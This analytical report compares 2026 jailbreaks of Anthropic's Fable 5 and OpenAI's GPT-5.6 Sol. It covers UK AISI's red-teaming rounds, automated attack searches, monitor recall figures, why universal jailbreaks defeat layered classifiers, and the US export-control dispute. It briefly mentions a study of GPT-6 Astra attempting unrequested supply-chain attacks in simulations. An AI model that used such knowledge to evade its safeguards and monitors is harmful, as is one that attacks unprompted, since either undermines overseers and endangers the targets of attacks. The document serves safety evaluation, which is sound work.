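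In late August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply-chain designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her ruling concerned a different decision under different laws, so it doesn't show why Lutnick acted. But it makes the suspicion of retaliation more reasonable, since the administration had already treated the company unlawfully that year. However, the government defended the designation in court for months but gave up the export controls in under three weeks, which suggests that it wanted changes from Anthropic more than it wanted to punish the company.

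### How the controls ended

By Sunday, 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. Sacks wrote that the administration thought the problem should be easy to solve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". By Tuesday, the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more achievable deal, which included a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

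Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a letter citing "significant progress". Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

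On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

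Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, came back first, for a list of approved American users, and the public model, Fable 5, followed once it had a new classifier. That order makes sense if the government was worried about both who had Mythos 5 and what the public could get out of Fable 5.

### The new classifier

With the government's help, Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says fewer than 1% of cases still get through, and that in those cases Fable 5 may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company published no figure for variations on the technique, which a determined attacker would try next.

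The drawback for ordinary programmers is false alarms on harmless requests. Anthropic promised to reduce these over the following weeks but didn't say how common they were. Before the order, it had reported that fewer than 5% of sessions were handed over to Opus 4.8. Without a comparable figure for July, nobody outside the company can say how much usefulness Fable 5 lost.

The security benefit was probably small, because an attacker blocked by the new classifier can switch to one of the weaker models that matched Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests.

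### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, Lutnick's letter of 30 June names three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post is more specific:

| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do |
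|---|---|
| Access before release | Let government partners test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help |
| Information sharing | Notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, submit new safeguards for testing, share threat reports before publication, and join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
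| Joint research | Create teams for shared government priorities and provide computing power and testing expertise |
| A common standard | Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard |

Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. It also announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, a programme for outside researchers to submit them, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

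Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The full terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping them. Lutnick seemed satisfied by September. When asked whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side"* (2026).

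## What did the UK AI Security Institute find in GPT-5.6 Sol?

Eight days after Fable 5 became publicly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far. The disclosure is one paragraph in a long system card. UK AISI's website doesn't describe the finding, so outsiders rely almost entirely on OpenAI's account.

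### The finding

According to OpenAI, some of these jailbreaks got the model to complete long agentic tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often developed a jailbreak within hours. The jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public benchmarks of offensive hacking, so an attacker using one would apparently have nearly all of the model's hacking ability.

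OpenAI thinks this kind of jailbreak matters most, because serious hacking takes many steps. The company designs its safeguards around three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. It also wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. It therefore lets only vetted users run large-scale agentic searches for vulnerabilities and develop chained exploits. UK AISI's testers got long agentic help with vulnerabilities and exploits despite the public safeguards.

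A jailbroken Sol would not necessarily have been able to cause any of the three catastrophes. Even with reduced safeguards, the model had produced only parts of attacks on hardened browsers. Attacks on poorly defended targets are a more immediate worry, and OpenAI itself thinks the model's gains could be used against them at scale.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models UK AISI attacked. It says in the card that its descriptions of safeguards cover all three unless it names one, so the finding may apply to Terra and Luna as well as Sol.

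### Rounds of attack and repair

In repeated rounds, UK AISI reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, and UK AISI attacked again. If the changes blocked the attacks already reported, any universal jailbreak found in a later round got through in another way. The new attacks may have closely resembled the old ones. OpenAI doesn't describe how much they differed, but it reports that UK AISI expects further testing to find "similar jailbreaks".

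A UK AISI tester with grey-box access could see which check had caught a request, read the monitor's reasons, and compare them with the policy before trying again. An ordinary user whose request fails can't tell whether a classifier flagged the topic or the monitor flagged the answer, or how close the request came to getting through. This kind of test is most reassuring when the testers fail, because someone without inside information would probably fail too.

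### What this means for an ordinary attacker

UK AISI showed that skilled people could find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but not how long a criminal would have needed. Expert testers who could read the monitor's reasoning often needed hours, and someone without that access might need weeks or give up. The results therefore don't prove that OpenAI failed in its aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, though they don't suggest that it succeeded either.

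The testers were also unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so they were likely to find some in GPT-5.6. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, states that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, although it isn't known whether the testers used it on GPT-5.6.

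The effort required varies much more between models. In the same report, AISI describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A similar figure for Sol would be more useful than knowing only that jailbreaks exist.

A criminal would also risk a ban, because trial and error produces many suspicious attempts. UK AISI's testers presumably didn't have to worry about being banned, and OpenAI doesn't report whether its account-level monitoring would have flagged them.

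But several things favour the attacker. Inside information helps someone design a jailbreak, but using a finished one usually only requires sending the right inputs. OpenAI gives no indication that UK AISI's jailbreaks needed special access to run. If someone found the same method and shared it, less skilled people could use it without repeating the search. Potential attackers also far outnumber government testers and have no launch date to meet. Bans are most useful while an attacker is still searching, because OpenAI has fewer warning signs once a jailbreak evades the monitors from the first message.

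### What OpenAI left out

The published account has no numbers for UK AISI's work. It omits:

- how many rounds there were and when they took place
- how many people worked on the jailbreaks, and for how many hours
- how often each jailbreak succeeded
- which public benchmarks UK AISI used and how the jailbroken model scored
- whether UK AISI tested the final fixes before the launch

Knowing how many hours each round took would be especially informative. If the first jailbreak took three hours and the last took 60, that would be good evidence that the repairs were making attacks harder, even though UK AISI succeeded every time. If the last also took three hours, the repairs had achieved very little against this kind of tester. OpenAI's phrase "often developed within hours" fits both cases.

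OpenAI reports that some jailbreaks "allowed for" the completion of long agentic tasks, which could mean that they worked nearly every time or only occasionally. A success rate would help to show which.

OpenAI wrote that as of the launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. This is weaker than saying it had fixed them all, and OpenAI doesn't claim that UK AISI confirmed the fixes. OpenAI says its internal safeguards report has more information, some of it unsuitable for publication. There may be good reasons to withhold technical details, since attackers read system cards, but the number of rounds or the hours per jailbreak would help them very little.

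OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the finding and UK AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fuller report before the company decided the safeguards were sufficient for general release.

### Automated search and the 0% result

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks using software that automatically generated and refined attacks. The search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip.

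This search produced the attack that solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks before OpenAI strengthened its defences and none afterwards. With blocking off, the same attack solved about eight times as many tasks, so the outer safeguards were stopping most of what it attempted even before OpenAI's changes.

OpenAI reports a 0% success rate for one particular attack, which OpenAI knew in full when it designed the fixes. It also reports that UK AISI succeeded every time. The two results are consistent because UK AISI could change its attacks whenever OpenAI changed the defences. Similarly, a spam filter that blocks every copy of last week's scam email may still let through a new one next week.

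The timing also fits this explanation. OpenAI published the 0% figure on 26 June, in the system card for the limited preview. Thirteen days later, it still reported universal jailbreaks in every round and expected UK AISI to find more. Without dates for the rounds, it isn't certain that UK AISI broke the safeguards after these particular fixes, but neither result rules that out.

CyberGym also gives credit only for solving a whole task, so an attack could get some prohibited answers and still score 0%. This is a sensible measure for long operations, where a few stray answers may be of little use, but the 0% doesn't mean that the safeguards blocked every harmful request.

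The automated search gave OpenAI a strong attack to train against, and the fall from 10.0% to 0% shows that the company could fix a weakness once it understood the problem. But despite using an enormous amount of computing power, the search missed some of what a few skilled people with inside information could find.

### The private testers

Four private organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They used both human experts and automated methods, and they too could read the monitor's reasoning and see live classifier labels. Some already knew OpenAI's policies and systems from working on earlier launches.

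Their main task was to find universal jailbreaks. An attack first had to produce prohibited output on several different examples. OpenAI then tested the attacks that succeeded on longer tasks, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, to see whether they also worked when the model used tools over many steps.

OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings from this testing before the launch. It doesn't say how many there were, how many were universal, or whether the private testers checked the fixes. The claim covers only what these four organisations found. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about UK AISI's jailbreaks, and UK AISI is the only outside tester that OpenAI reports as expecting further jailbreaks.

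### How much the monitor misses

OpenAI measured its monitoring system on a set of difficult examples. Some came from real traffic, some from its investigations of misuse, and some were synthetic. The relevant measure is recall, the share of high-risk material that the system catches. OpenAI published it in both the preview card and the July card:

| Cyber material | Recall on 26 June | Recall on 9 July |
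|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| The model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |

The system got slightly better at recognising dangerous prompts between the two cards and slightly worse at recognising dangerous answers. The overall figure for biology was 94.8%. The monitor was noticeably weaker on cyber material, perhaps because attackers and defenders make so many of the same requests.

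A recall of 80.6% means the system missed about one in five of these hard cases, which is not the same as a one-in-five chance of completing an attack. If a plan needed five high-risk steps and the system missed each one independently with a probability of 19.4%, it would miss all five about once in 3,600 attempts. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps.

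A universal jailbreak undermines the assumption that the monitor's misses are independent. The attacker keeps using the same trick, so whatever made the monitor miss the first step may make it miss the second and third. The recall figure is therefore useful for judging how the system handles difficult requests, but it is a poor guide to how the system handles an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak.

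### Sol's own refusals

In addition to the monitor and classifiers, the model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests. It did this better than GPT-5.5, the previous model, on ordinary cyber safety tests. OpenAI scored Sol at 0.981 out of 1 on examples from real use, compared with 0.928 for GPT-5.5, and at 0.998 on synthetic examples, compared with 0.975.

Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for a stronger model, includes a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts that OpenAI tried on several models with the other safeguards removed. Sol refused 59.0% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 57.0%, which is well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI cautions that attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier models, so Sol's result was bound to look bad and doesn't represent normal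 use.

Even with that caveat, the comparison helps explain UK AISI's success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company concentrated on the outer layers for GPT-5.6, adding the classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and then invested more in the model's own resistance for Astra. Sol therefore seems to have depended heavily on its classifiers and monitor to stop determined attackers, and those were the parts of the system that UK AISI's testers could watch as they worked.

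### The precedent of GPT-5.5

UK AISI had similarly jailbroken OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in that model's system card that the institute had found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked, because the version it had received was misconfigured. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. It reported that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found.

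In both launches, UK AISI quickly found a universal jailbreak and OpenAI made changes, but the public never learned whether UK AISI could jailbreak the final version. Both times, OpenAI could say that it had dealt with what other testers had found.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 are too little evidence to conclude that the new safeguards were no better. OpenAI gives no exact time for GPT-5.6 and doesn't describe how much UK AISI could see of GPT-5.5's safeguards. If the testers had better access the second time, the safeguards could have improved even if breaking them took a similar number of hours. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That may well be true of ordinary traffic, but no public evidence shows that the change slowed UK AISI down.

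### What came out before and after the launch

The finding became public on 9 July. The safeguards section of the 26 June preview card does not mention UK AISI's jailbreaks or the private testers, although the private testing had begun more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI concluded in that card only that the safeguards were sufficient for the preview period. By July it had extended that judgement to general availability, while also reporting that UK AISI had broken the safeguards in every round.

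One innocent explanation is that UK AISI's results weren't ready in June. OpenAI doesn't say when the rounds began, so it's unclear whether it already knew of a universal jailbreak when it published the preview card. At least the early customers were a small group of partners, who posed less risk than the general public.

As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's list of posts had nothing on Sol's safeguards, although it included a post about GPT-5.5's hacking capabilities. Its separate list of safeguards research had nothing on Sol's jailbreaks either.

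OpenAI had promised that UK AISI would test the model further, but it hasn't published any results. On 3 August, OpenAI updated the online card with new tests of a different kind of attack, in which malicious instructions are meant to override the model's original ones, but it left the passage on UK AISI unchanged. Three days later, it released a new version of Sol for ChatGPT with the same set of safeguards. The contents page of that version's card lists no new safeguard test by UK AISI.

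In September, OpenAI reported that it had tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and that none had produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. These may have included UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, in which case the result would suggest that OpenAI had learned from them. But Astra was a different model with much stronger refusals, so the result can't confirm that the repairs to Sol had worked. OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and then took steps to mitigate them. The section on jailbreak testing in Astra's system card lists no results from UK AISI.

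UK AISI returned to Sol in September for another purpose. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compared how often Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 attempted attacks that nobody had asked for. This comparison concerns the models' own conduct rather than jailbreaks, which involve a user who wants the harmful help.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, also covered Sol. The models had to find their own way into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to measure hacking ability, so the results don't show whether its testers could still get past Sol's safeguards five months after OpenAI released the model.

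## Which jailbreaks were more serious?

Judging by what testers got the models to do, the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were more serious than anything publicly documented in Fable 5. They worked on many kinds of hacking request, and some kept working through long tasks. With the technique Amazon found, Fable 5 produced routine code review and one simple exploit. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 comes closer to the Sol results, and one could reasonably rank Fable 5 first because its flaw was in a publicly available product.

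### The cases side by side

In June 2026 there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale with four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic drafted them just after a dispute about its own model. The table below uses more criteria and separates the two Fable 5 findings because they differ a great deal.

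A fact is "documented" if someone with direct knowledge has described it publicly and nobody in a similar position has contradicted it. Most of these people work for the company concerned.

| Criterion | Fable 5: Amazon's finding | Fable 5: UK AISI's jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol: UK AISI's jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One kind of request (disputed) | Several areas of hacking, mainly in single questions (documented) | Universal within cybersecurity (documented) |
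| Time and skill | A simple rewording, found within days of launch (documented) | Experts: a few hours for single questions, about two more days for agentic tasks (documented) | Experts: often within hours (documented) |
| Tester's access | No inside view of the safeguards reported (unknown) | Launch version of the safeguards; how much of their workings testers saw (unknown) | Grey-box (documented) |
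| Length of task | Code review and one exploit demonstration; number of steps (unknown) | Sometimes several steps, no reliable long task (documented) | Some complete long tasks (documented) |
| Capability kept | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently preserved on public benchmarks (documented, without scores) |
| Model behind the safeguards | Mythos 5's skills (documented) | Mythos 5's skills (documented) | Sol's skills, roughly level with Mythos 5 on network attacks (documented) |
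| Same help from other public models | Yes according to Anthropic, no according to officials (disputed) | Unknown | Unknown |
| State of repair at release | Unrepaired; Anthropic's later fix blocks over 99% of cases (documented) | Testing still under way; any specific fix (unknown) | OpenAI had worked on the reported attacks; whether the fixes held (unknown) |

The two disputed cells both concern Amazon's finding, and they amount to one disagreement, over whether the technique opened up Mythos-level hacking.

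### Why breadth counts for so much

OpenAI bases its threat model on who might attempt a catastrophic attack, such as mid-tier states, cyber-terrorists and criminal groups. It believes a lack of skill, staff time, hardware and money holds them back. A single forbidden answer does little to relieve these shortages, but a model that works through the whole operation could replace much of the missing skill and labour, so OpenAI worries most about jailbreaks that can be reused at every step.

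If a 50-step task needs a separate bypass at every step, and each bypass works 90% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. With a universal bypass that either works throughout or fails at the start, the chance could be as high as 90%. This illustration assumes that the steps are independent, the attacker gets one try at each, and nothing else goes wrong.

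The second assumption matters because if the attacker can retry each failed step once, the chance of success at each step rises to 99%, and the chance of finishing all 50 rises to about 60%. A narrow or unreliable jailbreak is therefore weak only if blocked requests have consequences, such as a ban, or if each new bypass takes work to design. OpenAI assumes the latter when it argues that needing separate jailbreaks would greatly increase the resources an attack requires.

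Long tasks also give the safeguards more material to check. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench with its safeguards on and didn't try to evade them, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early turns of such a task can look like ordinary programming. 10a Labs, a firm that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a model with similar protection, found that the classifiers detected the overall operation once enough pieces had appeared together. This may be why UK AISI could get single answers from Fable 5 in a few hours but still couldn't complete long tasks reliably two days later.

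### What were the safeguards holding back?

How serious a jailbreak is also depends on what the model can do with its safeguards off, since even a perfect jailbreak of a weak model does little harm. UK AISI tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published on 17 July, describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

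OpenAI reported that Sol completed the whole chain in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards, completed it in 6 of 10. The one-attempt difference between Sol and Mythos 5 could easily be chance.

| Test, without safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
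| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences (23 steps) | Never completed; reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed; reached step 21, number of attempts not given |
| UK AISI's expert-level tasks | 95.0%, give or take 9.8 points | No percentage given; "comparably to Mythos Preview" |
| CyScenarioBench, which tests coordination of an attack | 28% average success on 11 challenges | 47.0% average success on 9 challenges |

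The expert-level tasks are short, separate problems in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. Scores from different reports can't be compared directly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 an average of 71.4% on UK AISI's expert tasks in the spring, while OpenAI's July card gives the same model 85.0%. The tasks or the way UK AISI ran them probably changed in between. For the same reason, the 73% that UK AISI gave Mythos Preview in the spring can't replace the missing Mythos 5 percentage, even though UK AISI rated the two models as comparable. Using it would make Mythos 5 look far behind Sol. The safest conclusion is that Sol and Mythos 5 both did better than GPT-5.5 when UK AISI tested them against it.

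Mythos 5 looks stronger than Sol on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark built by the security company Irregular. Mythos 5 scored 47.0%, according to Anthropic's system card for a later model, as quoted in the onyxdigital blog post *It was in the system card*. Anthropic defines this score as a success rate averaged over the challenges, so Sol's 28% average is a closer match than the 7 of 11 challenges it solved at least once, which the blogger thinks is the fair comparison. Mythos 5 attempted only nine challenges. If those were all among Sol's 11 and Mythos 5 had failed the other two completely, it would still have averaged about 38%. Differences in how Irregular and Anthropic ran the models could explain some of the remaining gap.

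Anthropic's other tests also suggest that Mythos 5 is very good at building exploits. In ExploitBench, it used more than half of the 41 V8 flaws to run its own code. In another test, Anthropic asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in fully patched open-source projects. It took control of the program in 13 of about 830 cases, while Opus 4.8 never did.

Sol found new flaws in real products too. Irregular gave it 197 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and it solved 19. One flaw let people change and delete data in a widely used database when they had read-only access. Another let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found.

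However, UK AISI's test networks are small and simple, nobody is defending them, and the model starts with access to the network and a target. UK AISI concluded that each model could attack a small company network with weak security under those conditions, which is much easier than breaking into an international bank. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol never completed an attack on hardened software. OpenAI says Sol had little trouble searching widely but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into real control.

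So Sol and Mythos 5 were close on network attacks, but Mythos 5 was probably somewhat better at building exploits and coordinating an attack. A jailbreak that completely removed Fable 5's safeguards might have been slightly more serious than an equivalent jailbreak of Sol, but nobody has publicly shown one.

### The case for ranking Sol's jailbreaks first

UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol did what both companies say they fear most. Anthropic once defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present". The Sol jailbreaks seem to have come close to meeting that demanding definition within cybersecurity.

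They would also have given an attacker abilities that were hard to get elsewhere. An attacker could instead have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without outside monitoring. But UK AISI found that the best of these at the time, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. Another option was GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had jailbroken in six hours, but it finished the chain in only two of ten attempts. OpenAI hasn't said which tasks UK AISI completed with the jailbroken Sol, so weaker models might have managed them too. Still, a jailbreak that preserved Sol's abilities should have been useful for tasks that those models couldn't do.

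The contrast with Amazon's finding is sharp if Anthropic's tests are right. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker no more capability than existing tools scores zero overall, however simple or widespread it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect it.

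By that rule, Amazon's technique gets the lowest rating and the Sol jailbreaks get a higher one.

The whole comparison depends on that rule, though, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. If officials were right that the technique unlocked more than that, it would get a real score, probably a high one for ease of use.

### The case for ranking Fable 5's flaw first

Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5, a model that anyone could use. The researchers only had to describe the job differently, and other users could have done the same by accident. The model was on the market with this weakness for three days.

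The known Sol jailbreaks posed less of an immediate threat. UK AISI found them with grey-box access and reported them to OpenAI before the general release. As far as anyone has reported, no outsider knew the methods. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which seems reasonable.

Officials also knew less about Fable 5 on 12 June than is known now. They knew that a simple rewording had got past the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking skills, but they couldn't be sure how much further the technique would go. Anthropic's tests of other models on the same flaws became public only on 30 June. An official who had to decide within hours could reasonably have treated a small, live jailbreak as more urgent than a larger one that the developer was already working on.

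However, this is mostly an argument about urgency. The danger of a live flaw depends on how much help it provides, and the public evidence suggests that this one provided very little. The contrast between a live flaw and a repaired one is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI hadn't shown that all its repairs worked, and UK AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks, so Sol probably went on sale with undiscovered universal jailbreaks. Fable 5 may have too, since UK AISI was still trying to extend its attack when Anthropic released the model.

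The Sol jailbreaks were clearly more serious than Amazon's finding in what they unlocked, but Amazon's finding was easier to use and more exposed. Someone would have to believe the officials' undocumented claim about Mythos-level capabilities to rank Amazon's finding higher overall.

### What UK AISI's work on both models can settle

The fairest comparison uses UK AISI's results rather than Amazon's, because UK AISI is the only organisation known to have attacked both models' safeguards. It got Sol to complete some long tasks but couldn't reliably do the same with Fable 5 in the time it had.

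At face value, Fable 5's safeguards held up better. But there are several reasons to doubt that the difference is as large as it looks:

- UK AISI had a short window for Fable 5 and several rounds for Sol.
- It had grey-box access to Sol's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had the same for Fable 5.
- It had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks while testing Fable 5. If the Sol rounds came later, its testers may have started with better tools.
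- "Often developed within hours" describes the quicker successes with Sol. Some jailbreaks may have taken much longer.

UK AISI warned against comparing its results across models, so the hours and days can't be used as a score. The testers still achieved different results with the two models, but a longer test of Fable 5 might have produced the same result as with Sol.

Other tests give some evidence that Fable 5 was hard to break. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about five days on an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks, much as UK AISI had. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5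 complied with none. That last result is weak evidence about new attacks, because UK AISI quickly succeeded with single questions.

None of these testers ran the same attacks on Sol. For example, the 5% can't be compared with the 10% that OpenAI's best automated attack achieved before its repairs, because the tasks and attackers were different.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". They didn't last a day for single questions. For long tasks, they had held for a little over two days when Anthropic published the result, and the testers were still making progress. OpenAI's aim, that an attacker should need "considerable time and effort", is too vague to test in this way.

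The jailbreaks UK AISI demonstrated on Sol were more serious than the one it demonstrated on Fable 5, because they were reliable enough to complete at least some long tasks. It is much less certain that Sol's safeguards were weaker. The evidence suggests they were, but a test with equal time and access for both models could reverse that conclusion.

Such a test has become less likely for newer models. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had let UK AISI test Mythos 5.

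### Pliny's claim of 24 July

On 24 July, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a single technique that jailbreaks all leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI are not known to have confirmed this. Pliny's June claim about Fable 5 is a reason for caution. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed it, and outsiders couldn't check the screenshots.

The new claim is also about a different kind of universality, which is working on every company's model. A technique can do that and still unlock only one kind of answer, or get past a model's trained refusals but not the classifiers. To show that it is as serious as UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol, Pliny would have to use it for a range of prohibited hacking tasks, including long ones, with the normal safeguards running. If it passed that test on both Sol and Fable 5, it would be a more serious finding than any in the table, but it wouldn't be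 a reason to rank one model's safeguards above the other's.

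## How did reporters compare the two cases?

After OpenAI published UK AISI's finding on 9 July, reporters variously described the Sol jailbreaks as "similar" to the Fable 5 flaw, the "same" as it, or potentially "more severe". The published evidence supports "more severe" fairly well and "similar" only loosely, but doesn't support "same" at all. Some reports also attributed the comparison to UK AISI, but the passage in OpenAI's system card about UK AISI's tests doesn't mention Fable 5.

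### Fortune: "similar"

Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, compared the two cases on the evening of 10 July. They wrote in their opening sentence that Sol "likely has security vulnerabilities similar to" the one in Fable 5, citing the British agency's findings. The headline on the article itself makes the same comparison and ends with "British agency says".

Further down, the reporters write that the jailbreaks "appear similar" based on the system card's description, which is more accurate than the headline. They reached this conclusion themselves by comparing OpenAI's summary with what they knew of Amazon's finding. Someone who saw only the headline would think that UK AISI had judged the two models to be alike. UK AISI had tested both, but it had warned against using the effort its Fable 5 jailbreak took to compare that model with others.

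Forlini and Kahn see a similarity because both jailbreaks unlocked abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, that ordinary users weren't supposed to have. That is true of almost any cyber jailbreak, and "finding vulnerabilities" meant different things in the two cases. Amazon's researchers unlocked a kind of code review that OpenAI lets any GPT-5.6 user request, while UK AISI unlocked long agentic tasks.

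In June, Fortune (2026) had quoted the post in which Moussouris called Amazon's method "Defense Oriented Prompting" and not a jailbreak, which gave another reason to doubt that the two cases were similar. Readers of the July article needed to know that the Fable 5 half of the comparison was disputed.

The article otherwise mostly matches the system card. It says that the testers had privileged access, which probably sped up their work, that OpenAI made repairs, and that UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. It also notes that OpenAI didn't describe the repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell how robust they were.

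The article goes further than the card in two places. It reports UK AISI as saying that the jailbreaks were "relatively easy to discover", but the card says only that the testers, who were experts and could see the monitor's reasoning, often developed them within hours. The article also says that users could get the jailbroken model to "autonomously hack into systems". The card describes long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits, but OpenAI doesn't report that UK AISI tried to break into anyone's network with a jailbroken model.

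Fortune also asked specialists about the finding. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, a "specialist collaborator" with the Commerce Department's standards institute, said that people should not treat it as "catastrophic or irrelevant". She worried more that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws while defenders still relied on slow human decisions about what to patch and contain. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the AI security company AISLE and a former Anthropic employee, said that patching UK AISI's jailbreaks was necessary but "only closes those specific attack instances". The card supports his point, because UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to the earlier ones. Both comments are about the Sol finding and the state of cyber defence, so they don't support the comparison with Fable 5.

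### 3DNews: "the same"

On 11 July, the Russian technology site 3DNews used a stronger word, saying in its headline that the "same" vulnerabilities had turned up in OpenAI's model. It attributed the announcement to UK AISI, but OpenAI announced the finding in its own system card.

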